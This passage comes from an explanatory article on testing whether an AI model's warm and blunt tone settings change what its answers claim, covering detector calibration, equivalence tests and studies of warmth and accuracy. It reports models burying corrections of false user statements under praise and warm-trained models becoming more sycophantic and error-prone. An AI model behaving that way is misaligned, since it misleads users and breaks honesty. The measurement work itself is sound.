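Three of the four models missed about half of the implied entailments. The exception was the model trained on ANLI, a dataset of examples chosen because earlier models got them wrong. ANLI also has the largest share of implied entailments.

With the three usual labels, training on INLI raised accuracy on its test pairs from 77.8% to 90.9% and changed accuracy on the four standard collections by little more than a percentage point at most. With all four labels, T5-XXL got 88.5% of the implied entailments right, compared with 94% for people. GPT-4o, given eight examples in its prompt, got 60.8%. Part of that gap may be due to GPT-4o labelling implied entailments as explicit, which would matter less to a tester. The prompted models also date from 2024 or earlier.

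The improvement only partly carries over to other kinds of text. A model trained on the indirect answers scored 96.5% on similar pairs but 69.5% on the social norms. A model trained on the social norms scored 91.3% on similar pairs and 79.6% on the indirect answers. Havaldar and colleagues call the results impressive but warn that INLI may not prepare a model for medical, legal or other formal texts. Advice about a lease or a report could be just as unfamiliar to the model. Havaldar and colleagues add that an implication may hold for some readers and not others, depending on their culture and experience.

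### Corrections that readers miss

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines corrections whose implied meaning can conflict with their stated meaning. A user mentions something false, and the model corrects it in a way that sounds like agreement.

The researchers turned multiple-choice exam questions into false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. They gave each statement to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three kinds of prompt: a question about whether it was true, a student's request for search terms about it, and a professor's request for academic papers about it.

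Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then marked four kinds of phrase in the answers:

- explicit refutation, such as "is false";
- indirect pushback, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification";
- praise, such as "excellent and insightful";
- confirmation, such as "validates your finding".

Its labels agreed fairly well with those of native speakers, with a kappa between 0.67 for Yoruba and 0.78 for English.

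When the user asked for search terms or papers, 65.3% of the answers pushed back at all, and typically fewer than half of those contained an explicit refutation. Of all answers to such requests, 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or confirmation (60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro), and most models tended to put the affirmation first. As in the example of the report with four compliments, criticism was a small part of the text. The answers averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback.

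The researchers recruited 300 crowdworkers who spoke English, German or Chinese to read such answers. Each person saw five answers of one type: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. They rated the accuracy of the false statement from 1 to 5 before and after reading the answer. They also listed search terms they would use, which kept them from guessing the study's purpose and showed that they had read the answer.

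Only explicit refutation reliably lowered English and German speakers' accuracy ratings of the false statement. English speakers rated it as inaccurate 46.7% of the time after an explicit refutation and 28.7% of the time after indirect pushback. For German speakers, the figures were 43.8% and 28.6%. Even after an explicit refutation, more than half of the ratings were wrong or undecided, perhaps because the refutation was easy to overlook in a long technical answer.

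Chinese speakers reacted differently. Their ratings changed significantly only in response to answers that affirmed the statement first and then pushed back indirectly. The Chinese-speaking group also reported more education than the others, so language may not be the cause. Either way, a tester can't assume that a phrasing English speakers understand will work equally well in every language.

The study shows that an answer can contain a correction and still fail to correct many readers. It is weaker evidence about the effect of tone alone, because it compared answers the models had produced rather than edited versions of one answer. The explicit answers may also have been shorter or clearer in other ways. A tester can avoid this problem by changing only the order or directness of a single answer.

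### Ways to catch implied meaning

One remedy is to use an NLI model trained on implied entailments. The INLI dataset is public, and a model trained on it takes no more compute per check than an ordinary NLI model. The results above are good evidence that this works on text like INLI, but a tester checking advice would probably need labelled examples of her own. The model would not help with the reordered report, because both versions contain the same sentences and a reader's sense of what matters isn't a claim in either.

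The training could also make a two-way test too lenient. A model trained to detect implied meaning might label "your savings will be gone" as implied by "money could get a little tight", and W2, the weakened warm answer, would pass. The tester can guard against this by keeping INLI's four labels and recording when B states a warning that W2 only implies, instead of counting both as entailment.

The tester can also generate the implied claims before matching. A language model reads each answer and lists what the user would probably conclude from it, and the tester compares these lists along with the stated claims. For the two answers about the report, the blunt version's list might include "the report needs a new conclusion before anyone sees it", and the warm version's might include "the report is nearly ready". This could detect the effect of the compliments, which the NLI model can't. It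 requires only one more model call per answer, plus the matching.

The evidence for this method is indirect. Gemini-Pro wrote good implied entailments for INLI, but it started from meanings that people had already recorded. A model that works from the answer alone may invent an implication, or choose one when readers would disagree about what the answer implies. GPT-4o's 60.8% is another reason for caution, although newer models may do better. The tester should have people check a sample of the generated conclusions before she relies on the rest.

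The generator's input also needs to include the user's question, because praise for a font implies little unless the user asked about the report. The prompt should be limited to what the adviser seems to think, so that the generator doesn't use the café owner's figures to supply the warning missing from W2.

The most direct check is to ask readers a comprehension question, with a separate group for each version, as in the rating test for hedges. For the report, the question could be "According to this feedback, should he send the report now, correct a few details first, or rewrite it?" If most readers of one version choose "rewrite it" and most readers of the other choose "correct a few details", the versions convey different things, even if every stated claim matches. If most readers of both the blunt verdict and the font remark choose "rewrite it", readers of the font remark understood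 the hint.

The question shouldn't give away the answer. "When will her savings run out?" reveals that they will, which W2 never states. It is safer to start with an open question, such as "What is the main thing she should take from this?", and ask the multiple-choice question afterward. It also helps to hide the purpose among other questions, as *Pushback in a Haystack* did, because people who expect a test read more carefully than ordinary users. If real users know which tone they have chosen, the readers should know it too, since that knowledge can change what they infer.

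Readers cost far more than model calls, and the tester needs more of them to detect a smaller difference. If 90% of readers understand the warning in one version and 50% understand it in the other, about 20 readers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference like the one between explicit and indirect pushback among English speakers, roughly 47% against 29%, would take about 113 readers per version. Testing 100 questions in two tones would then require 22,600 responses, so most testers could afford this only for a small sample of answers.

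Paid readers also have nothing at stake in the answer. A café owner about to sign a lease may read it more closely than a crowdworker would, or she may be more likely to see what she hopes for in it, and testing crowdworkers' comprehension doesn't show which.

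## Designing a test of a model's tone settings

A test of tone settings should measure whether changing the tone changes the claims more often than asking twice in the same tone does. The tester first needs a detector, which is a method or combination of methods for marking a pair of answers as changed or unchanged.

### Rewriting one answer or generating two

The tester can have a model rewrite one answer both warmly and bluntly, or she can ask the question afresh under each setting. With rewriting, the source answer determines which claims both versions should contain. If it includes the claim that the savings run out in month five and the warm version omits it, the claim was lost in the rewriting. Rewriting is therefore a good way to learn which kinds of claim a warm tone tends to drop or distort.

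Generating a new answer under each tone setting measures what users get. A model on its warm setting may never produce a warning, and a test that rewrites an existing answer can't detect that. But new answers also differ by chance, so the test needs a baseline for how much they differ under the same setting.

The main result should come from fresh answers, because good rewrites don't guarantee them. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses more warmly while preserving their exact meaning, and checked a random 50 against the originals. The models they trained on these rewrites made more errors when answering new questions. Testing only the rewrites would have missed this, even if every rewrite had passed.

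### Choosing questions and checking the tone

Some of the questions should give the model something to soften, such as bad news or a user's mistaken belief, because a test with only neutral questions could miss much of warmth's effect on accuracy. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points above the original models' on plain questions, and 11.9 points above when the user expressed sadness.

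The tester also has to confirm that the warm answers sound warmer, and an automatic score may not be enough. Ibrahim and colleagues used both human ratings and SocioT Warmth, a score that compares how probable a text is after phrases like "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues later tested that score on pairs of responses that people had rated for empathy. It matched people's judgments of which response was more empathetic only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, while a prompted Gemini model matched them 80% of the time.

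Length may be part of the reason. The score agreed with people on 51% of pairs with similar lengths, but on only 12% of pairs in which one response was short and neutral. Empathy isn't quite the same as warmth, but it is still worth asking a few people which of two answers sounds warmer.

### The same-tone baseline

To measure the baseline, the tester generates several answers to each question under each setting. Five warm and five blunt answers give 25 cross-tone pairs, 10 warm pairs and 10 blunt pairs. She runs the detector on all of them and compares the share of cross-tone pairs it flags with the average of the shares it flags for warm pairs and for blunt pairs.

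*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) uses a similar design for any change to a prompt. It measures how similar answers to the original prompt are to each other, then compares this baseline with how similar they are to answers to the changed prompt. For tone settings, the baseline is better if it includes both tones, because warm answers may vary more among themselves than blunt ones do.

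Without the baseline, ordinary fluctuation can look like an effect. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examined whether models change their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options are reordered. Only one model, gpt-6-luna, changed its answers clearly more often after reordering than after the same question was repeated.

Some of the variation comes from the software that runs the model. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that restarting that software or reordering the same requests could change whether an answer was right. It also tested software shortcuts that in theory leave the output unchanged, and 70% of the changes they caused were in the tenth of questions where the model's choices between words were closest. Long answers were also more likely to change.

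Two shortcuts that store numbers less precisely doubled the rate of changes. If only the warm setting uses such a shortcut, the shortcut could cause a difference that looks like an effect of tone. The tester should run both settings on the same system and alternate between warm and blunt requests.

### Measuring the detector's mistakes

The detector will miss some changes and flag some pairs that make the same claims. Its sensitivity is the share of changed pairs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of unchanged pairs that it passes. Pauli and colleagues' planted errors are a useful model for measuring both, but their texts are short and they didn't deliberately soften any advice. The tester can build her own set in three steps:

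1. She collects 200 pairs of warm and blunt answers that people have read closely and judged to make the same claims.
2. She copies the pairs and plants one change in each copy, with 50 changes of each type.
3. She runs the detector on all 400 pairs.

The results might look like this, with invented counts:

| Planted change | Example in a warm answer | Flagged, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out the $7,500 | 45 |
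| Addition | "Most landlords will let you cancel in the first year" | 41 |
| Weakening | "You might want to take another look at the lease" | 27 |
| Contradiction | "Gone by the end of month nine" | 47 |

The detector flags 160 of the 200 changed pairs, so its sensitivity is 0.80. If it also passes 180 of the 200 unchanged pairs, its specificity is 0.90.

The 0.80 is an average over four equally common types of change, but the detector handles softened advice poorly. If 70% of the real changes were weakenings and 10% were of each other type, the sensitivity would be 0.64. A tester who expects mostly weakenings should plant more of them, or weight the four sensitivities by how common she thinks each type is.

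Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, so people should read a random sample of the fresh pairs, including some that the detector passed. The unchanged pairs should include warm answers with plenty of sympathy, since the detector may mistake kind remarks for new claims.

### Correcting the observed rate

The detector's flags consist of real changes it caught and false alarms on unchanged pairs:

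observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and is well known in epidemiology, where disease tests make the same two kinds of error. If the detector flags 18% of cross-tone pairs, the corrected rate is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.70, or about 11%.

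In 1,000 pairs, that means about 114 have changed and 886 have not. The detector flags 91 of the changed pairs and 89 of the unchanged ones, so almost half of its flags are false alarms.

The raw rate can be too high or too low, depending on the true rate, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For this detector, it is too high if fewer than a third of the pairs have changed and too low if more than a third have.

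The formula can also give a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how many pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The classifier had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so false alarms alone could produce an observed rate of 3.2%, and the paper set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was lower. In a tone test, a corrected rate of zero would mean that false alarms could explain all the flags, but some pairs might still have changed.

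The sensitivity and specificity are estimates too, and their uncertainty carries over into the corrected rate. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues' standard error is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

p is the observed rate in n pairs, and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ unchanged pairs, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ changed ones. With one cross-tone pair for each of 500 questions and the 400 test pairs above, the standard error is about 3.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate of 11% runs from about 4% to 19%. Treating the sensitivity and specificity as exact would give a misleadingly narrow interval of about 7% to 16%.

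Most of the extra uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, because most pairs are unchanged. Adding 400 unchanged pairs to the test set would lower the standard error to 2.9 points, while adding 400 planted errors would hardly affect it. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten labelled examples of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

### Correcting each kind of pair separately

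The same-tone rate also needs correcting, and the detector may be more accurate on same-tone pairs because they look more alike. Suppose it flags 13% of same-tone pairs. With the specificity of 0.90 from the cross-tone pairs, the corrected same-tone rate is about 4%, so tone seems to add 7 points. But if the specificity on same-tone pairs is 0.95, the corrected rate is about 11% and tone adds less than 1 point, which means almost all of the apparent effect came from using the wrong specificity.

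Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an error of this kind in a comparison of two models' accuracy. He measures a judge's quality by J, its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Correcting those results with the same calibration for both models ranked the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence.

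J is also the denominator of the correction formula, so when J is small, a slight error in the specificity can change the result a lot. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each condition and the difference between them. For a tone test, this means planting errors in same-tone pairs too, which roughly doubles the labelling. If J is close to zero for either kind of pair, no correction can make the result reliable, and the tester needs a better detector.

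### Showing that the difference is small

After correcting both rates, the tester subtracts the same-tone rate from the cross-tone rate. The difference, called the excess, is her estimate of how much tone changes the content.

An excess that isn't significantly different from zero doesn't show that the settings make the same claims. A test with 20 questions would miss all but the largest effects. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a test that shuffles answers between two prompts to see whether the difference between them could be chance. It notes that a non-significant result means only that the chosen similarity score detected no shift in meaning.

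In an equivalence test, the tester instead checks whether the excess is smaller than a margin she stated in advance. She might allow tone to add at most 5 points. The model then passes if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the excess is below 5, which is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 5% level. In the table, an excess counts as significant if the whole interval is above zero.

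| Excess | 90% interval | Significantly above zero? | Within the 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | −4 to 10 | No | Not shown |
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | No | Yes |
| 2 points | 1 to 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 points | 6 to 12 | Yes | No |

The top two results are non-significant, but only the second is evidence of sameness. The third shows a real effect small enough to accept.

The interval has to allow for the fact that answers to one question resemble each other. With 200 questions and 25 cross-tone pairs for each, the detector gives 5,000 verdicts. If it flags 18% of them and the tester treats them as independent, the standard error of the observed rate is about 0.5 points. If all 25 verdicts on a question always agreed, it would be 2.7 points. The right value is somewhere in between, and she can estimate it by resampling whole questions:

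1. Draw 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keep all the answers to each.
2. Redraw the calibration pairs in the same way, separately for cross-tone and same-tone pairs.
3. Recalculate both corrected rates and the excess.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the excess as the interval.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used the same approach with 82 scientific papers in place of questions. Each pair with a planted error is a copy of an unchanged pair, so the tester should redraw the two together in the second step.

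A narrow margin requires many questions. Suppose the detector flags 13% of both cross-tone and same-tone pairs, J is 0.70, and the tester compares one pair of each kind per question. She would need about 1,140 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the excess is below 5 points, even if the true excess is zero. This estimate assumes that the two verdicts on each question are independent and ignores uncertainty in the calibration. Generating more answers per question would reduce the number of questions needed.

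### Reporting the types of change

The tester should report omissions, additions, weakenings and contradictions separately, and say which setting dropped or added the claim, because a single figure for the excess can hide a dangerous pattern. With a 5-point margin, a warm setting that drops the main warning in 4% of answers could pass as easily as one that only adds a harmless tip in 4% of answers.

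Each type can have its own margin. For medical questions, she might accept 5 points of additions but only 1 point of contradictions or weakened warnings. She has to choose these margins before seeing the results, because otherwise she could set each one just above the model's score.

Correcting the rate of each type separately requires more than the four sensitivities, because the detector may label a weakening as an omission. The planted errors can be used to measure how often it gives each label to each type, and Lee and colleagues describe a version of the correction for more than two categories. If a type is rare, its corrected rate may be too uncertain to use. Having people read all the flagged pairs and reporting the counts, along with the detector's sensitivity to that type, is then more informative.

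### Why equal accuracy isn't enough

A developer might hope to skip all this by checking that the warm and blunt settings get the same score on a set of questions with known answers. Here is how two settings that both score 80% could perform on 100 questions:

| | Blunt answer right | Blunt answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warm answer right | 60 | 20 |
| Warm answer wrong | 20 | 0 |

On 40 questions, one setting is right and the other is wrong. If both settings have accuracy a, and a is at least 0.5, this can happen on at most a fraction 2(1 − a) of the questions. At 98% accuracy, the limit is only 4%.

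*One Bias Score, Two Factors* points out that accuracy also limits how often reordering the options can change an answer. Across the models and conditions it tested, the rate of changed answers had a correlation of −0.94 with accuracy on separate questions. A low rate may therefore mean mainly that the questions are easy for the model, so the tester needs to include some that the model often gets wrong.

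Ibrahim and colleagues used McNemar's test, a paired significance test that compares the number of questions only one model got right with the number only the other got right. This suits their question of whether warmth reduces accuracy, but the test can miss changes in individual answers. In the table, both numbers are 20, so the test would find no difference, even though there are 40 questions that only one of the models got right.

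Accuracy also misses changes that don't affect the grade. Two wrong answers can contain different errors, and two answers with correct figures can give different advice, as the blunt answer B and the weakened warm answer W2 do in the café example.

### The dispute over warmth and accuracy

A test of whether warmth itself makes models less accurate depends largely on what the warm models are compared with. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on warm rewrites of 1,617 real conversations and compared each with its original on four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

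Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, because any further training can damage a model. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. The 2025 preprint included only two cold models. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 added GPT-4o as the third, and the share of conditions with a significant difference between warm and cold fell from about 90% to 79%. They also softened the title, changing "makes them less reliable" to "can reduce accuracy".

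The cold models are good evidence that the conversations and the training procedure don't always cause harm, but they don't show what the same conversations would have done without rewriting. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold texts may differ in more than warmth. The cold texts were direct and concise, which could help a model answer factual questions and offset damage from the training. GPT-4o's cold version was also trained at a lower learning rate than its warm version, so gentler training may explain part of the difference between their results.

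Shi and colleagues added the missing control. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original responses and once with warm rewrites. These are the changes in score from the untrained models on the four question sets that both studies drew on:

| Questions | Llama: no rewriting / warm | Qwen: no rewriting / warm | DeepSeek: no rewriting / warm |
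|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −0.02 / −0.06 | −0.05 / −0.09 | −0.14 / −0.05 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −0.09 / −0.09 | −0.09 / −0.06 | −0.03 / −0.02 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | −0.16 / −0.08 | +0.32 / +0.34 | −0.26 / −0.11 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −0.02 / −0.03 | −0.03 / −0.04 | −0.10 / −0.09 |

The warm model did worse than the one trained without rewriting in four of the 12 comparisons, better in seven and the same in one. Two of the four losses were on trivia, where Shi and colleagues counted only exact matches, which they note can penalise a paraphrase close in meaning. They conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, and that warmth isn't the root cause.

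This is good evidence that not all of a warm model's losses compared with its original come from warmth. It doesn't show that Ibrahim and colleagues' models would have lost as much without the warm rewriting, because the studies differ. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, but made one pass through them instead of two, and their models had at most 8 billion parameters. Two of their four tests were multiple-choice, which leaves a warm model less room to soften an answer than the free-text questions in the earlier study.

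The mismatch also doesn't explain why cold training did so little harm, since the cold models learned from the same kind of conversations. Perhaps cold rewriting protects a model from that harm, while warm rewriting and no rewriting don't. Rewriting may also have changed more than the tone. Shi and colleagues' Llama model lost 0.14 on school mathematics after training on the original responses but gained 0.02 after training on the warm ones, and warmth alone seems unlikely to explain that difference.

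The *Nature* version came out before Shi and colleagues' paper, so it doesn't address the new control. Its most relevant evidence comes from an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three of the original models to be warm without retraining them, so training data can't explain the resulting losses. These losses were smaller and less consistent, although they reached 14 points for one model when users stated a false belief.

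Shi and colleagues' own prompting results also vary. The warm instruction from the earlier study lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 0.732 to 0.620. It halved Llama's medical reasoning score but raised its mathematics score from 0.390 to 0.646. Shi and colleagues suspect that the detailed instruction helped Llama organise its reasoning. If so, the mathematics gain comes from the prompt's length or detail, and a tester should compare a warm instruction with a blunt one of equal length and detail.

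A better training study would use four versions of the same conversations, one with the original responses and three with neutral, warm and cold rewrites by the same model. The neutral rewrites would separate the effect of warmth from the effect of rewriting. Every version would need the same training settings, and people would have to check far more than 50 rewrites for lost content.

Even that study would not test content invariance if it only graded answers for accuracy. Ibrahim et al. and Shi et al. measured how often each model was right, honest or safe, but didn't check whether warm and blunt answers to the same question made the same claims. The warm and cold models in the *Nature* study answered the same questions, so comparing their answers claim by claim would be a natural place to start.
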